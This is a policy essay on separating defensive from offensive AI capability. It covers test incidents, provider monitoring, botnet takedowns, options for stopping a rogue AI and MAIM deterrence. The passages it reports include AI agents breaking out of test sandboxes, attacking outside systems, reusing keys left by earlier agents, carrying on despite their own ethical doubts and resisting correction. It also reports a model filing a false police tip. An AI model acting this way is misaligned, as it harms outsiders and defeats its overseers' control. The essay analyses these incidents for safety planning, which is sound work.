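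Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. That rate doesn't necessarily apply to other tests, because the runs influenced each other: one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Some agents also received faulty instructions, which led them to conclude that the task had no permitted solution, but others misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

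According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic later reviewed the case and found that Mythos 5 was "very difficult to shift" from the attack, even after the company told the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people.

AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert, but the agents had been active for three days by then. The alert came from general network security, because nobody was monitoring the test as it ran. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered it soon enough. It now plans to justify internet access case by case, limit where agents can go, and monitor tests in real time.

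### Dual use or poor isolation

A harmless task can also go wrong on the open internet. In July 2026 Anthropic had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked the tip as spam. Filling in the form took no offensive ability, so the incident is a useful comparison for the cyber tests.

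| Test | How agents reached outsiders | Contribution of dual use | Contribution of poor isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | They broke out of the sandbox | The ability under test also defeated the barrier | Agents shared an internal service, and monitors were missing |
| Anthropic and Irregular | Through a connection that should have been closed | Agents had the skill and the instructions to break in | Nobody had checked the connection |
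| AISI, cyber ranges | Through a connection left open on purpose | Agents could write malicious code and had no classifiers | Agents could contact anyone |
| Anthropic, example tasks | Through ordinary web pages | None | The agent could submit forms on real sites |

Poor isolation explains most of the Anthropic and AISI cases. On a closed network, the models would have been just as capable but could not have reached outsiders. Their dual-use abilities made the consequences worse, because an agent that can break into a network does more damage through an accidental connection than one that can only fill in forms.

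Defense and offense are harder to separate in the OpenAI case. A sandbox is software, and ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software, so testers can trust the sandbox less as a model's score rises. OpenAI could have isolated the agents better and has since done so, but the next model may find flaws that this one missed.

OpenAI's experience is also a warning about the compromise that AISI is now adopting. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access and could install software only through an internal service. That service was meant to be safe, but the agents escaped through it. A limited connection needs further barriers behind it, so that a single flaw is not enough to let an agent out. The safest arrangement would be to copy every necessary tool into the range beforehand and disconnect the range completely, though this would make the test less like a real attack.

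Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and refused to take part, while others raised the same doubts and then joined in. Neither dual use nor isolation explains why the agents kept going. Better training might have made more of them refuse. But a tester measuring the most a model can do cannot rely on its restraint, because the test is meant to find out what would happen without it.

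No outsider stole a test and used it in any of these cases, so the incidents do not confirm the worry about thieves. OpenAI's records do show that leftovers can be useful, since agents from a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on a shared system and used them to regain control of it. The incidents mainly show that a test can harm outsiders even when nobody has decided to attack them, a danger the original argument left out. Breakout time gives no warning of this danger because it measures the delay after a decision to attack.

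### One model with different safeguards

Companies also try to separate defense from offense in the models they sell. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and OpenAI gives only selected users access to GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions. The companies aim to let trusted defenders find and repair flaws with abilities that other customers cannot use.

Sorting people in this way is easier than sorting their requests. A defender and an attacker may both ask a model to find a flaw in a program and prove it is real. A classifier that blocks every such request stops much of the defender's work, and one that allows them all helps the attacker. The company can instead check who the customer is and which systems they are responsible for.

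The evidence suggests safeguards make a large difference. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often its model tried to compromise the systems around it during ExploitGym. With the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked what its models did in the three breaches. Both findings come from the companies themselves. They concern models that misbehaved without being asked to, so they are weaker evidence of how well the safeguards resist a person trying to get around them.

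The separation here is institutional, since the dangerous ability remains in the model's weights. Companies already switch off their classifiers for testers, so a company may be able to turn its own model to offensive use as quickly as it can change the settings. Outsiders have to deceive the model, pose as a trusted user or steal the weights. The reported intrusion through a vendor's systems suggests that the list of trusted users is a weak point, and the list grows with every defender the company tries to help.

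Restrictions on one model also lose value when a competitor catches up. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. AISI's results partly support them, since GPT-5.5 did as well on The Last Ones as the first version of Mythos Preview. The newer version finished twice as many attempts, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic's partners received it too. A head start of a few months can still be useful if defenders spend it repairing important software.

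### Monitoring by the provider

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see what customers ask the model to do. In November 2025 Anthropic reported using this access to uncover an espionage campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude agents against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in September, investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts and warned the victims.

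Anthropic did this by reading records on its own systems and ceasing to serve particular customers, without having to break into the attackers' computers. This kind of monitoring is therefore technically well separated from attack, unlike counter-AI tools that would have to act on somebody else's machines.

The information collected by monitoring AI models for misuse is hard to separate from offensive capability. A provider that looks for attackers also has to examine the work of honest customers, including their code and descriptions of their networks. A bank that uses a model to find its own security flaws may leave the provider with a list of those flaws. Anyone who stole the list, or a government that could demand it, would have a guide to attacking the bank.

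False alarms give staff more to read. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 100 of them held by attackers, and an automatic monitor catches 99 per cent of the attackers but wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand. The monitor would flag 99 attackers and about 10,000 honest customers, so staff would have to look into roughly a hundred accounts for every attacker they found.

Providers can reduce the exposure by letting software do the first check, showing staff only the suspicious part of a conversation, and deleting the rest soon afterwards. But early deletion can destroy evidence needed later. Anthropic found its three breaches only because it still had test records going back to April, and an investigator who suspects a customer may need records just as old. Test records are less sensitive because they mostly describe fictional companies, so a provider can keep them longer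 with little risk to its customers.

Attackers can also make their work look legitimate. In the 2025 campaign, the attackers told Claude they worked for a security firm and were running defensive tests. A monitor with access only to the conversation may be unable to verify this, since a real tester would give the same explanation. The provider could ask for proof that the target's owner had agreed to the test, but this would make it harder for honest researchers to work anonymously.

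Outsiders have trouble judging how well such monitoring works. Security researchers complained that Anthropic's 2025 report lacked the technical details they needed to check its claims or look for the same attackers elsewhere. The provider also sees only what happens on its own service. If an attacker downloads a model with public weights and runs it on private computers, the developer can't review the activity or cut off access.

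## Stopping an AI system on machines that others control

A computer's owner can stop a program by ending it, disconnecting the computer from the network or cutting its power. Anyone else has to gain access to the computer, disable it or cut it off from the network. Doing this without the owner's consent is normally a crime, and when one state does it to another, it may be a hostile act.

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could shut its agents down without attacking anyone because they ran on machines it controlled. If the agents had copied themselves onto servers in several countries, OpenAI would have needed help from the servers' owners. Most owners would probably agree to remove them, but some would be impossible to find in time, and a hostile government might refuse.

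A court can authorize the police to enter a computer without the owner's consent, but they still need a technical way in, and a criminal could usually use the same one.

### Cleaning infected computers with a court's approval

The best precedents are operations against botnets, networks of computers that criminals control through malicious software. Each infected computer regularly contacts a command server for instructions. In April 2011, a federal court in Connecticut let the FBI replace the command servers of Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords. When an infected American computer sent a request, the substitute server sent the malicious program a command to stop. Within about a week, these requests fell from nearly 800,000 a day to under 100,000.

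Coreflood started again whenever an infected computer restarted, so the substitute servers had to keep repeating the order to stop. Deleting the program was a bigger step because it changed the owner's files. The FBI obtained written consent before deleting it from about 19,000 computers.

American courts have since approved deletions without the owners' consent. In 2021 a court in Texas let the FBI remove hidden remote-control programs from hundreds of American mail servers whose owners had not removed them. The FBI entered the servers through these programs, deleted them and tried to tell the owners afterwards. It did not repair the flaws that had let the intruders in. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had deleted another malicious program, PlugX, from 4,258 American computers.

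These operations achieved some technical separation between shutdown and offensive capability. The police used access that the malware had already created, so they gained no power over uninfected computers. But they could have ordered the infected computers to do almost anything the criminals could, and only the court's terms and their own restraint stopped them.

The American warrants also covered only computers in the United States. Sekoia, a French security company that had taken over an address from which PlugX received orders, let each country decide whether to clean the computers on its territory. This respected national authority, but it took months. A rogue AI might have to be stopped faster than that, and there might be no command server to take over, because copies that can plan for themselves don't need orders.

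### The worm that tried to help

Somebody tried a faster method in August 2003. Blaster, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help), was spreading through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had fixed the flaw a month earlier, but many owners had not installed the fix. A week after Blaster appeared, an unknown author released a second worm, Welchia, which entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's fix and restarted the computer. The author also programmed Welchia to delete itself in 2004.

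Although Welchia was apparently meant to help, it sent out so many test messages while searching for new computers that it clogged networks, including the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. It also disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems and infected some banks' cash machines. Restarting a computer without warning can also be dangerous if it is controlling equipment or holding unsaved work.

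A counter-worm could generate less traffic than Welchia did, so the congestion does not show that every counter-worm must fail. The lack of consent is harder to fix. Administrators who knew their own systems might have delayed the repair or tested it first, but Welchia gave them no choice. It also had to break into machines the same way Blaster did, so an administrator who detected the break-in would have seen an attack. Changing the instructions it ran after entry would have made it an ordinary malicious worm.

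### Japan's active cyber defence law

In May 2025 Japan's parliament gave the government lasting powers to intervene on other people's computers, including those abroad. The police, and in the most serious cases the Self-Defence Forces, may enter a server being used for a major cyberattack and disable the attack. The government planned to have the whole system running by 2027.

The law provides institutional separation. An independent commission must normally approve each operation beforehand, but in an emergency officials can act first and report afterwards. Officials must also consult the foreign minister if the server is abroad. The government may collect some internet traffic to find attacks, but the law limits its analysis to technical data such as addresses and excludes communications that stay within Japan.

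The owner of a server in another country can see none of this, only an intruder. The owner may also be innocent, because attackers often work through hijacked computers. Japanese officials have argued that international law can excuse such an entry as a necessity when there is no other way to prevent grave and imminent harm. This is a reasonable argument for stopping an attack on a hospital's power supply. But the teams who carry out these operations need the same skills and knowledge of software flaws that they would use to attack a foreign network, and they may be able to switch to such an attack in the time it takes to choose another target.

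### Nuclear explosions as a last resort

Court orders and Japan's commission both depend on officials knowing which computers to enter. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers a much worse case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world and threatens the survival of the US government or of humanity. Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, looked for measures the United States might take alone and at short notice. He left out attempts to deter or persuade the AI, and local measures such as cutting power to data centres.

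His most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, which produces sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. At its strongest, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna.

Buildings offer a lot of protection. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the pulse about tenfold, so the same antenna inside would receive about 50 volts. Data centres, the most important targets, may be among the better-shielded buildings, but power lines are long and exposed. The attack might therefore damage a country's electricity supply more than the AI's computers. Vermeer thinks nobody could know the effect without trying it.

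One explosion would produce a field of at least three-quarters of the maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of Earth's land about 150. At that rate, covering all of Earth's land would take about 1,500, almost as many as the 1,550 long-range warheads that the 2010 New START treaty allowed the United States to deploy. The explosions would also have to be staggered, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one.

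The people fighting the AI would need electricity and communications too. If the AI had backups or shielded machines, the attack could leave it better off than its opponents.

Vermeer's most serious objection is that, without prior communication, the operation would "look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike". Other governments would see missiles rising and then lose power and communications, as they might at the start of a nuclear war. A nuclear state would have minutes to decide whether to believe an American explanation, and the equipment it needed to receive that explanation might be failing. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, which seems right unless extinction is nearly certain.

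### Shutting down the internet

Cutting off the internet might stop copies of an AI from spreading and working together. Vermeer considers three ways to do it, and each would require control over organisations that the United States does not own.

The internet is made up of networks whose operators tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest operators withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these operators are probably outside the United States, so the US government would have to get their cooperation or take control of them. An advanced AI might also find routes through smaller networks.

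The United States would have more power over the domain name system, which translates names such as those of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the main servers at the top of this system. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If they shut these servers down, stored copies of the records would keep many names working at first, but Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. People need the names much more than software does, so an AI that had saved the numerical addresses could keep using them while hospitals and banks lost their connections.

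The remaining method is to disconnect networks physically. More than a thousand exchange points connect networks to each other, and more than 600 undersea cables are in service or planned. A small share of the exchange points carry much of the traffic, and some of the busiest are in London, Frankfurt and Amsterdam. Disabling the busiest exchange points would slow the internet greatly, but satellites and companies' private links would still carry data. Disabling them without permission would mean sabotaging buildings in allied countries.

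Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without the internet to coordinate their work. They would also have to be thorough. If they cleaned 99.9 per cent of a million infected machines, a thousand would remain. If the number of copies then doubled every day once the network returned, the AI would be back on a million machines in ten days.

A government would find it hard to tell a shutdown imposed by another country from the start of a war. If it suddenly lost its financial system and much of its military communications, it would have reason to suspect the country responsible, whatever that country said about a rogue AI. If the United States instead asked foreign operators to disconnect their own machines, the request would be some evidence of good faith, but the process would take time and some operators would refuse.

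### Programs that spread to fight an AI

Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are somewhat more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative. He describes two. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the machines running the rogue AI and use up the computing power it needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would follow the rogue AI from machine to machine and delete it.

Both would have to break into computers and stay there, as Welchia did in 2003, and also overcome an opponent that adapts. The vermin would need to rewrite themselves to survive. Vermeer would like them to include a kill switch for use after the crisis, but he treats it as optional because the rogue AI might find it and use it to destroy the vermin.

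The hunter would be more precise and harder to control. It may need similar freedom to the rogue AI to defeat it, which would make the hunter more likely to go rogue itself. Vermeer suspects that nobody could make a hunter both strong enough to win and reliably under human control. The hunter's main advantage would be resources, since its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines. This advantage might make up for tight restrictions on the hunter.

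The owner of an infected machine would see an unknown program that had broken in, resisted removal and used processor time. The program might display a message saying it was there to stop a rogue AI, but malware could display the same message. Owners who believed it was an attack would try to stop it, and its operators would then have to decide whether to overcome people defending their own property.

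The hunter would not need the ability to break into machines whose owners consented to it. A company could install it on its own servers and give it permission to delete the rogue AI, much as people install antivirus software. It would protect only the machines of owners who agreed, but large cloud companies could cover a great many at once. Vermeer's summary suggests a similar approach, since he wants countries and companies to coordinate before a crisis so that they can respond locally and together.

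### When nobody knows whom to blame

The choice of response also depends on knowing that an AI is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises at RAND in which 50 participants in all, including analysts and current and former officials, played senior American officials advising the president. In the scenario, nobody knew who was behind a cyberattack that had turned vehicles, drones and water and power systems against their users, killing 26 people in Los Angeles.

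The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they preferred a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work closely with China immediately to lock down networks, which would be hard to do while the United States was mobilising against it.

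In the second half of the exercise, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading around the world. They wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also doubted that the government could switch off selected vehicles, robots or industrial systems, many of which belong to private companies or come from abroad.

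Some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical systems and isolating data centres that might be infected. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses. They mostly apply to machines whose owners would cooperate or whose government has legal power over them, so they carry little risk of hitting the wrong country.

The exercises are useful for finding gaps in planning, but they cannot show how a real government would behave. All the players were advising an American president, each session lasted only two hours, and the organisers eventually told them the answer. Real officials might wait much longer for an answer, especially if those responsible kept silent, unlike OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident.

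### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Most of these plans treat their resemblance to an attack as a problem, but one prominent proposal relies on the threat of attack for protection. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They expect states to threaten any rival that seems close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

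They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spies watch the project by reading its staff's messages and entering their devices or buildings.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage the training of the model, make chips fail more often or steal the model's weights.
3. The rival openly attacks data centres or their power plants by computer, or deletes the project's code.
4. Missiles or other physical weapons hit the data centres or power plants.
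5. The conflict spreads to many data centres or to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The best argument for MAIM is that a superintelligence would threaten other countries whether or not its owner meant them harm. An owner who kept control of it might gain weapons that nobody could resist, and losing control would endanger everyone, including the owner's allies. A promise to use the system peacefully would address only the owner's intentions. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to act, and they think governments should organise this pressure before it becomes a crisis.

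They also argue that large AI projects are easy to damage. Data centres are big, hot and dependent on outside power, and nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building underground could take three to five times as long and bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and saboteurs could still get inside. The threat does not depend on a treaty, and a country that expects sabotage may decide that racing ahead is pointless.

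The threat could also make agreements easier to enforce. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary pause would fail because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Under MAIM, a state that refused inspection would risk an attack, while one that accepted could show that its data centre served only ordinary customers. They want shared inspections and joint off-switches to eventually replace spying and sabotage.

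This is almost the reverse of the problem that Coe and Vaynman described, in which a host refuses inspection because the inspector might learn how to attack. If a data centre is already easy to hit, an attacker learns less from inspection and may gain a reason to hold back. The argument weakens as the host improves its defences, because details of the site become more valuable. Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly suggest that states agree not to fortify their data centres, citing the ABM Treaty as a model. Putting a concrete roof over a data centre would then count as a step towards dominance, as Jervis holds that shielding a city does.

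### Whether rivals could see and stop the project

A state cannot deter a project it does not know about. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI training may happen in hidden or scattered facilities. Even if the buildings are visible, a rival may misjudge what the model inside can do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the proposal understates this difficulty. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a related assumption, that outsiders can recognise a given level of progress while stopping it would still make a difference.

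In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer these and other critics. They accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say this risk comes from the race to superintelligence and exists with or without MAIM. They are right that frightened governments might attack even without MAIM. But under MAIM, governments would prepare attacks and treat them as legitimate, so a mistaken judgement could lead to action sooner. States would have to agree to MAIM's inspections before the inspections could reduce such mistakes.

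Red lines, the limits that would trigger a response, are also hard to define. Wildeford and Delaney worry that a country could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and build their own successors. According to their essay, another critic, David Abecassis, thinks this process might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier limits if it proved faster.

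They add that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and nobody has yet taken down the American power grid. But a blackout is sudden and obvious, while a company can hand research over to AI gradually. Two governments could honestly disagree for months about whether it had crossed the line.

The sabotage might not work for long either. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Stuxnet seems to have destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium, and the worm spread to many computers that had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. Wildeford and Delaney expect AI developers to recover in the same way by rebuilding data centres or moving the training elsewhere. Stealing the weights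 would narrow the gap between the two countries, but it would not stop the project, and there would then be two copies of a dangerous model.

Hendrycks and Khoja draw a more recent comparison with Iran, likening MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt the country's nuclear programme. The 2025 bombing shows that a state may attack a rival's technology before it becomes a weapon. But because of the bombing, inspectors no longer knew where the enriched uranium was. Sabotaging an AI project could similarly end the openness that MAIM relies on.

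### Whether the threat would deter

The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues raise a different problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. If sabotage only destroys the project, a state that gives up voluntarily loses about as much as one that continues and gets caught, so it has little reason to stop.

Suppose that success would be worth 100 to a country, the project costs 20, and sabotage destroys the project but does no other harm. The country gains on average by racing unless the chance of sabotage exceeds 80 per cent. If sabotage also did damage worth 100 elsewhere, the threshold would fall to 40 per cent. Deterrence therefore needs either very reliable sabotage or punishment that goes beyond the project, and such punishment brings the two countries closer to war.

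Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on defences, which would slow its research, and it might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning, other countries would know they faced a serious threat. The delay and information are real benefits, but they are less than mutual assured destruction is supposed to provide.

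Escalation is the greatest danger. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide that attacking an American AI project was too risky, and its threat to do so would not be credible. Hendrycks and Khoja's example of the power grid supports this objection. If vague nuclear threats have protected the grid, they could also protect data centres and the power plants that serve them, which are among MAIM's targets.

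Secrecy can also undermine deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert sabotage because training runs are unpredictable and often go wrong on their own, so the victim may not notice an attack. They also say that each side must know the other is ready to attack. But a developer who blames a software bug has received no warning and has no reason to slow down. Governments could announce the general threat and keep individual operations secret, but then every unexplained failure would look suspicious.

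Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the fear of sabotage can deter a project whoever the saboteur is. That may be true of the developer's decision to start, but RAND's exercises suggest that blame matters after an attack, since the players who blamed China wanted to prepare for war. A third country could exploit this by sabotaging an American project and letting China take the blame.

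They reject the charge that such threats are coercive and describe sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power. International law recognises self-defence against an armed attack, but training a model is not an armed attack under any ordinary reading. They expect norms to change once governments understand the danger. Until then, a country that bombed a data centre would struggle to persuade others that it had acted defensively.

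MAIM describes a real temptation, but it is much less convincing as a way of keeping the peace. Some of its measures, such as building data centres away from cities and holding talks about red lines, would be useful even to governments that reject the rest. MAIM is also meant to stop a project while it still depends on a few large sites, so it would do little against the scattered AI in Vermeer's paper.

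Other researchers at RAND want to put less weight on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) calls for the United States to prepare to withstand dangerous developments without trying to win the race or slow it down. The strategy still includes ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military forces, so it is not purely defensive.

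### What to prepare before a crisis

Vermeer concludes that countries should plan before a rogue AI appears, and the players in RAND's exercises also wanted a plan they could use. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and urge states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks against AI projects, partly to avoid using missiles. Sagan and Ostro advised waiting for a threat before building the defence, but their advice depended on decades of warning, and the players had a week. But a tool for stopping an AI on somebody else's machine can usually attack that machine as soon as the tool is ready.

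The amount of offensive capability varies greatly between preparations:

| Preparation | Access to other people's machines | Use in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| A tested plan for isolating one's own systems | None | Almost none |
| Backups and manual controls for power, water and hospitals | None | Indirect, by making retaliation less painful |
| Agreements with cloud companies and other governments to remove a rogue AI | By consent given in advance | Limited, unless somebody abuses or forges a request |
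| Secret software flaws and hidden access to foreign data centres | Without consent | Immediate |
| A self-spreading hunter | Without consent, on a very large scale | Immediate and hard to contain |

The first three deserve priority because they would help in most of the crises RAND imagined. They would also help after an ordinary cyberattack, so the money would not be wasted if no rogue AI appeared. Secure communications and a channel to China, which the players also requested, could prevent a defensive measure from looking like an attack.

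Keeping software flaws secret is much harder to justify, because a government that saves a flaw for an emergency must also leave it unrepaired on its own citizens' computers. The US National Security Agency kept a Windows flaw secret, and in April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many owners had not installed it. In May, attackers used the tool to spread WannaCry, a worm that locked files for ransom on more than 200,000 computers and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. Western governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

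Hidden access to a foreign data centre also carries a risk, because the owner may find it and see it as preparation for an attack. American officials treated the discovery of Chinese hackers in American power and water systems as evidence that China was preparing for wartime sabotage. China would have as much reason to suspect American access to its data centres, even if the United States meant to use it only against a rogue AI.

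Vermeer's reasoning gives some support for waiting to build self-spreading hunters. He assumes their builders could give them the necessary hacking ability because the rogue AI would already have it. If so, having a finished hunter in storage would help less than it seems, though building one during the crisis would leave little time to make it safe. Researchers could work on the control problem now, using isolated networks and hunters that run only where an owner has installed them. This work would still produce knowledge that an attacker could use, but it would not require stockpiling ways to break into other people's machines.

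## Who holds the power to shut a system down

Some tools for stopping a threat will always be usable for attack, so the remaining safeguard is to restrain the people who hold them. The first detailed plan to do this for nuclear technology, from 1946, would have taken all the dangerous work away from governments.

### An owner instead of an inspector

In January 1946 the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led its technical advisers, among them the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The State Department published their plan in March as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which historians usually call *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

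The advisers reasoned that peaceful and military atomic work share most of the same steps, from mining uranium to enriching it or turning some of it into plutonium in a reactor. They concluded that as long as nations competed in this work, inspection was "unworkable as a sole means of control".

The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, own the dangerous steps in developing atomic energy. It would control the world's uranium and run the plants that produced enriched uranium or plutonium in quantity. Nations and their citizens would lose the legal right to do this work, but could still do safer work such as medical research with radioactive materials.

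Ownership by the authority would make violations easier to recognise. Inspectors have to work out what each plant is for if countries may enrich uranium, but if only the authority may do so, any other plant is a violation whatever its purpose. The 1972 rule on warning radars had the same advantage because it restricted where a radar stood and which way it faced. The authority's staff would also be doing the most advanced work in the field, so they would be more likely than visiting inspectors to notice a new way to make a bomb.

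The authority could not have defended its plants against the host country's army. The advisers accepted this and proposed spreading the plants among several countries. This left the capability in place, but a government that seized the plants on its territory would alert the other countries and gain no great lead over them, because they would have plants of their own to fall back on.

The advisers also hoped for some technical separation, by mixing bomb material with other isotopes that would make it unusable in weapons. This works for uranium but not reliably for plutonium, since even the plutonium mixture from an ordinary power reactor can be explosive.

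### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Before presenting it in June 1946, Baruch added that violators would face swift punishment and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working.

The Soviets objected to this order because they would have had to let foreigners survey their uranium and run their nuclear plants while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and settle the controls later. The Americans would then have given up their bombs with no way of knowing whether the Soviets were building some. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none,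 with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet opposition then blocked it in the Security Council.

The veto mattered because the Soviets expected the Americans and their allies to outvote them in any international body, so an authority without vetoes might have seemed to them to be under American control. Stalin was already building a bomb, which Soviet scientists tested in 1949, and he might have rejected any version of the plan. But even two governments that wanted international ownership would have had to agree on who kept the weapons while the authority took over.

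### Peaceful explosions under observation

The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 left uranium plants under national control and went back to relying on inspection, but it used custody for peaceful nuclear explosives. Engineers in the 1960s hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig harbours and release natural gas, but a device that can dig a harbour can also destroy a city. The treaty therefore forbids members without nuclear weapons to make nuclear explosives of any kind. In return, Article V promised them the benefits of peaceful explosions at low cost, under "appropriate international observation". A nuclear-armed state would keep control of the device and detonate it for the customer.

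No country ever received an explosion under this promise. The IAEA published guidelines for the observers in 1973, but by then interest was fading. The United States gave up its programme in the 1970s after 27 test explosions because of radioactive contamination, public opposition and doubtful savings. The Soviet Union set off more than 100 on its own territory before stopping in 1988.

India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a device in 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Outsiders could not disprove this from the explosion itself, and whatever India intended, it had learnt how to make a bomb. International observers can confirm where an explosion happened and how large it was, but they cannot stop the country responsible from learning about weapons from it.

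In a 1976 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited each peaceful nuclear explosion to 150 kilotons, the same limit they had agreed for weapons tests, so that neither side could disguise a larger test as engineering. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would remove the distinction between peaceful explosions and weapons tests by banning all nuclear explosions, including any used to deflect an asteroid.

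### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

An AI company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, so a government that wants the model stopped only needs the power to order the company to do it. The US government used such a power in June 2026, without a law written for the purpose.

On 12 June Anthropic announced that it had received an order to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It disabled them for all customers, including Americans, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic may have had no narrower way to comply quickly, because providers of online services often do not know their users' nationality. The law firm advises other developers to consider whether they need to check nationality.

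The government did not publish the order, so its legal basis is known mainly from the company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Anthropic called it an export controls directive and said the order cited "national security authorities". American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which may explain why the order covered people by nationality as well as location. It is less clear how far those rules cover a model that answers questions online, since the customer never receives its weights.

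The public explanation was brief. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to the Commerce Department and mentions concerns about the models' security capabilities, but it is a press release, so it is weak evidence of the government's reasons. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that the department ended the order on 30 June, after 18 days.

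An order aimed at foreigners makes sense if officials fear what people might do with a model, but it would make little sense against a rogue AI, which is just as dangerous when its users are American. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how the government would handle a loss of control.

The case is more useful as evidence about leverage over other countries. With one unpublished order, the US government cut off users in allied and rival countries from two advanced models. A foreign bank that relied on either model to find flaws in its software would have lost that protection and had no say in the decision. The public record does not show that Washington demanded anything in return for restoring access, so it does not prove that the shutdown was used as pressure. But other governments now know that Washington could use a shutdown that way, and an American promise to use the power only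 for safety would be hard to verify.

Countries that fear losing access to American AI models have a reason to develop their own, which would increase the number of dangerous systems the world has to control. Nuclear fuel offers a precedent. In the 1970s Iran bought a share in Eurodif, an enrichment company based in France, but it received no enriched uranium after its 1979 revolution. Iranian officials have since cited this as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

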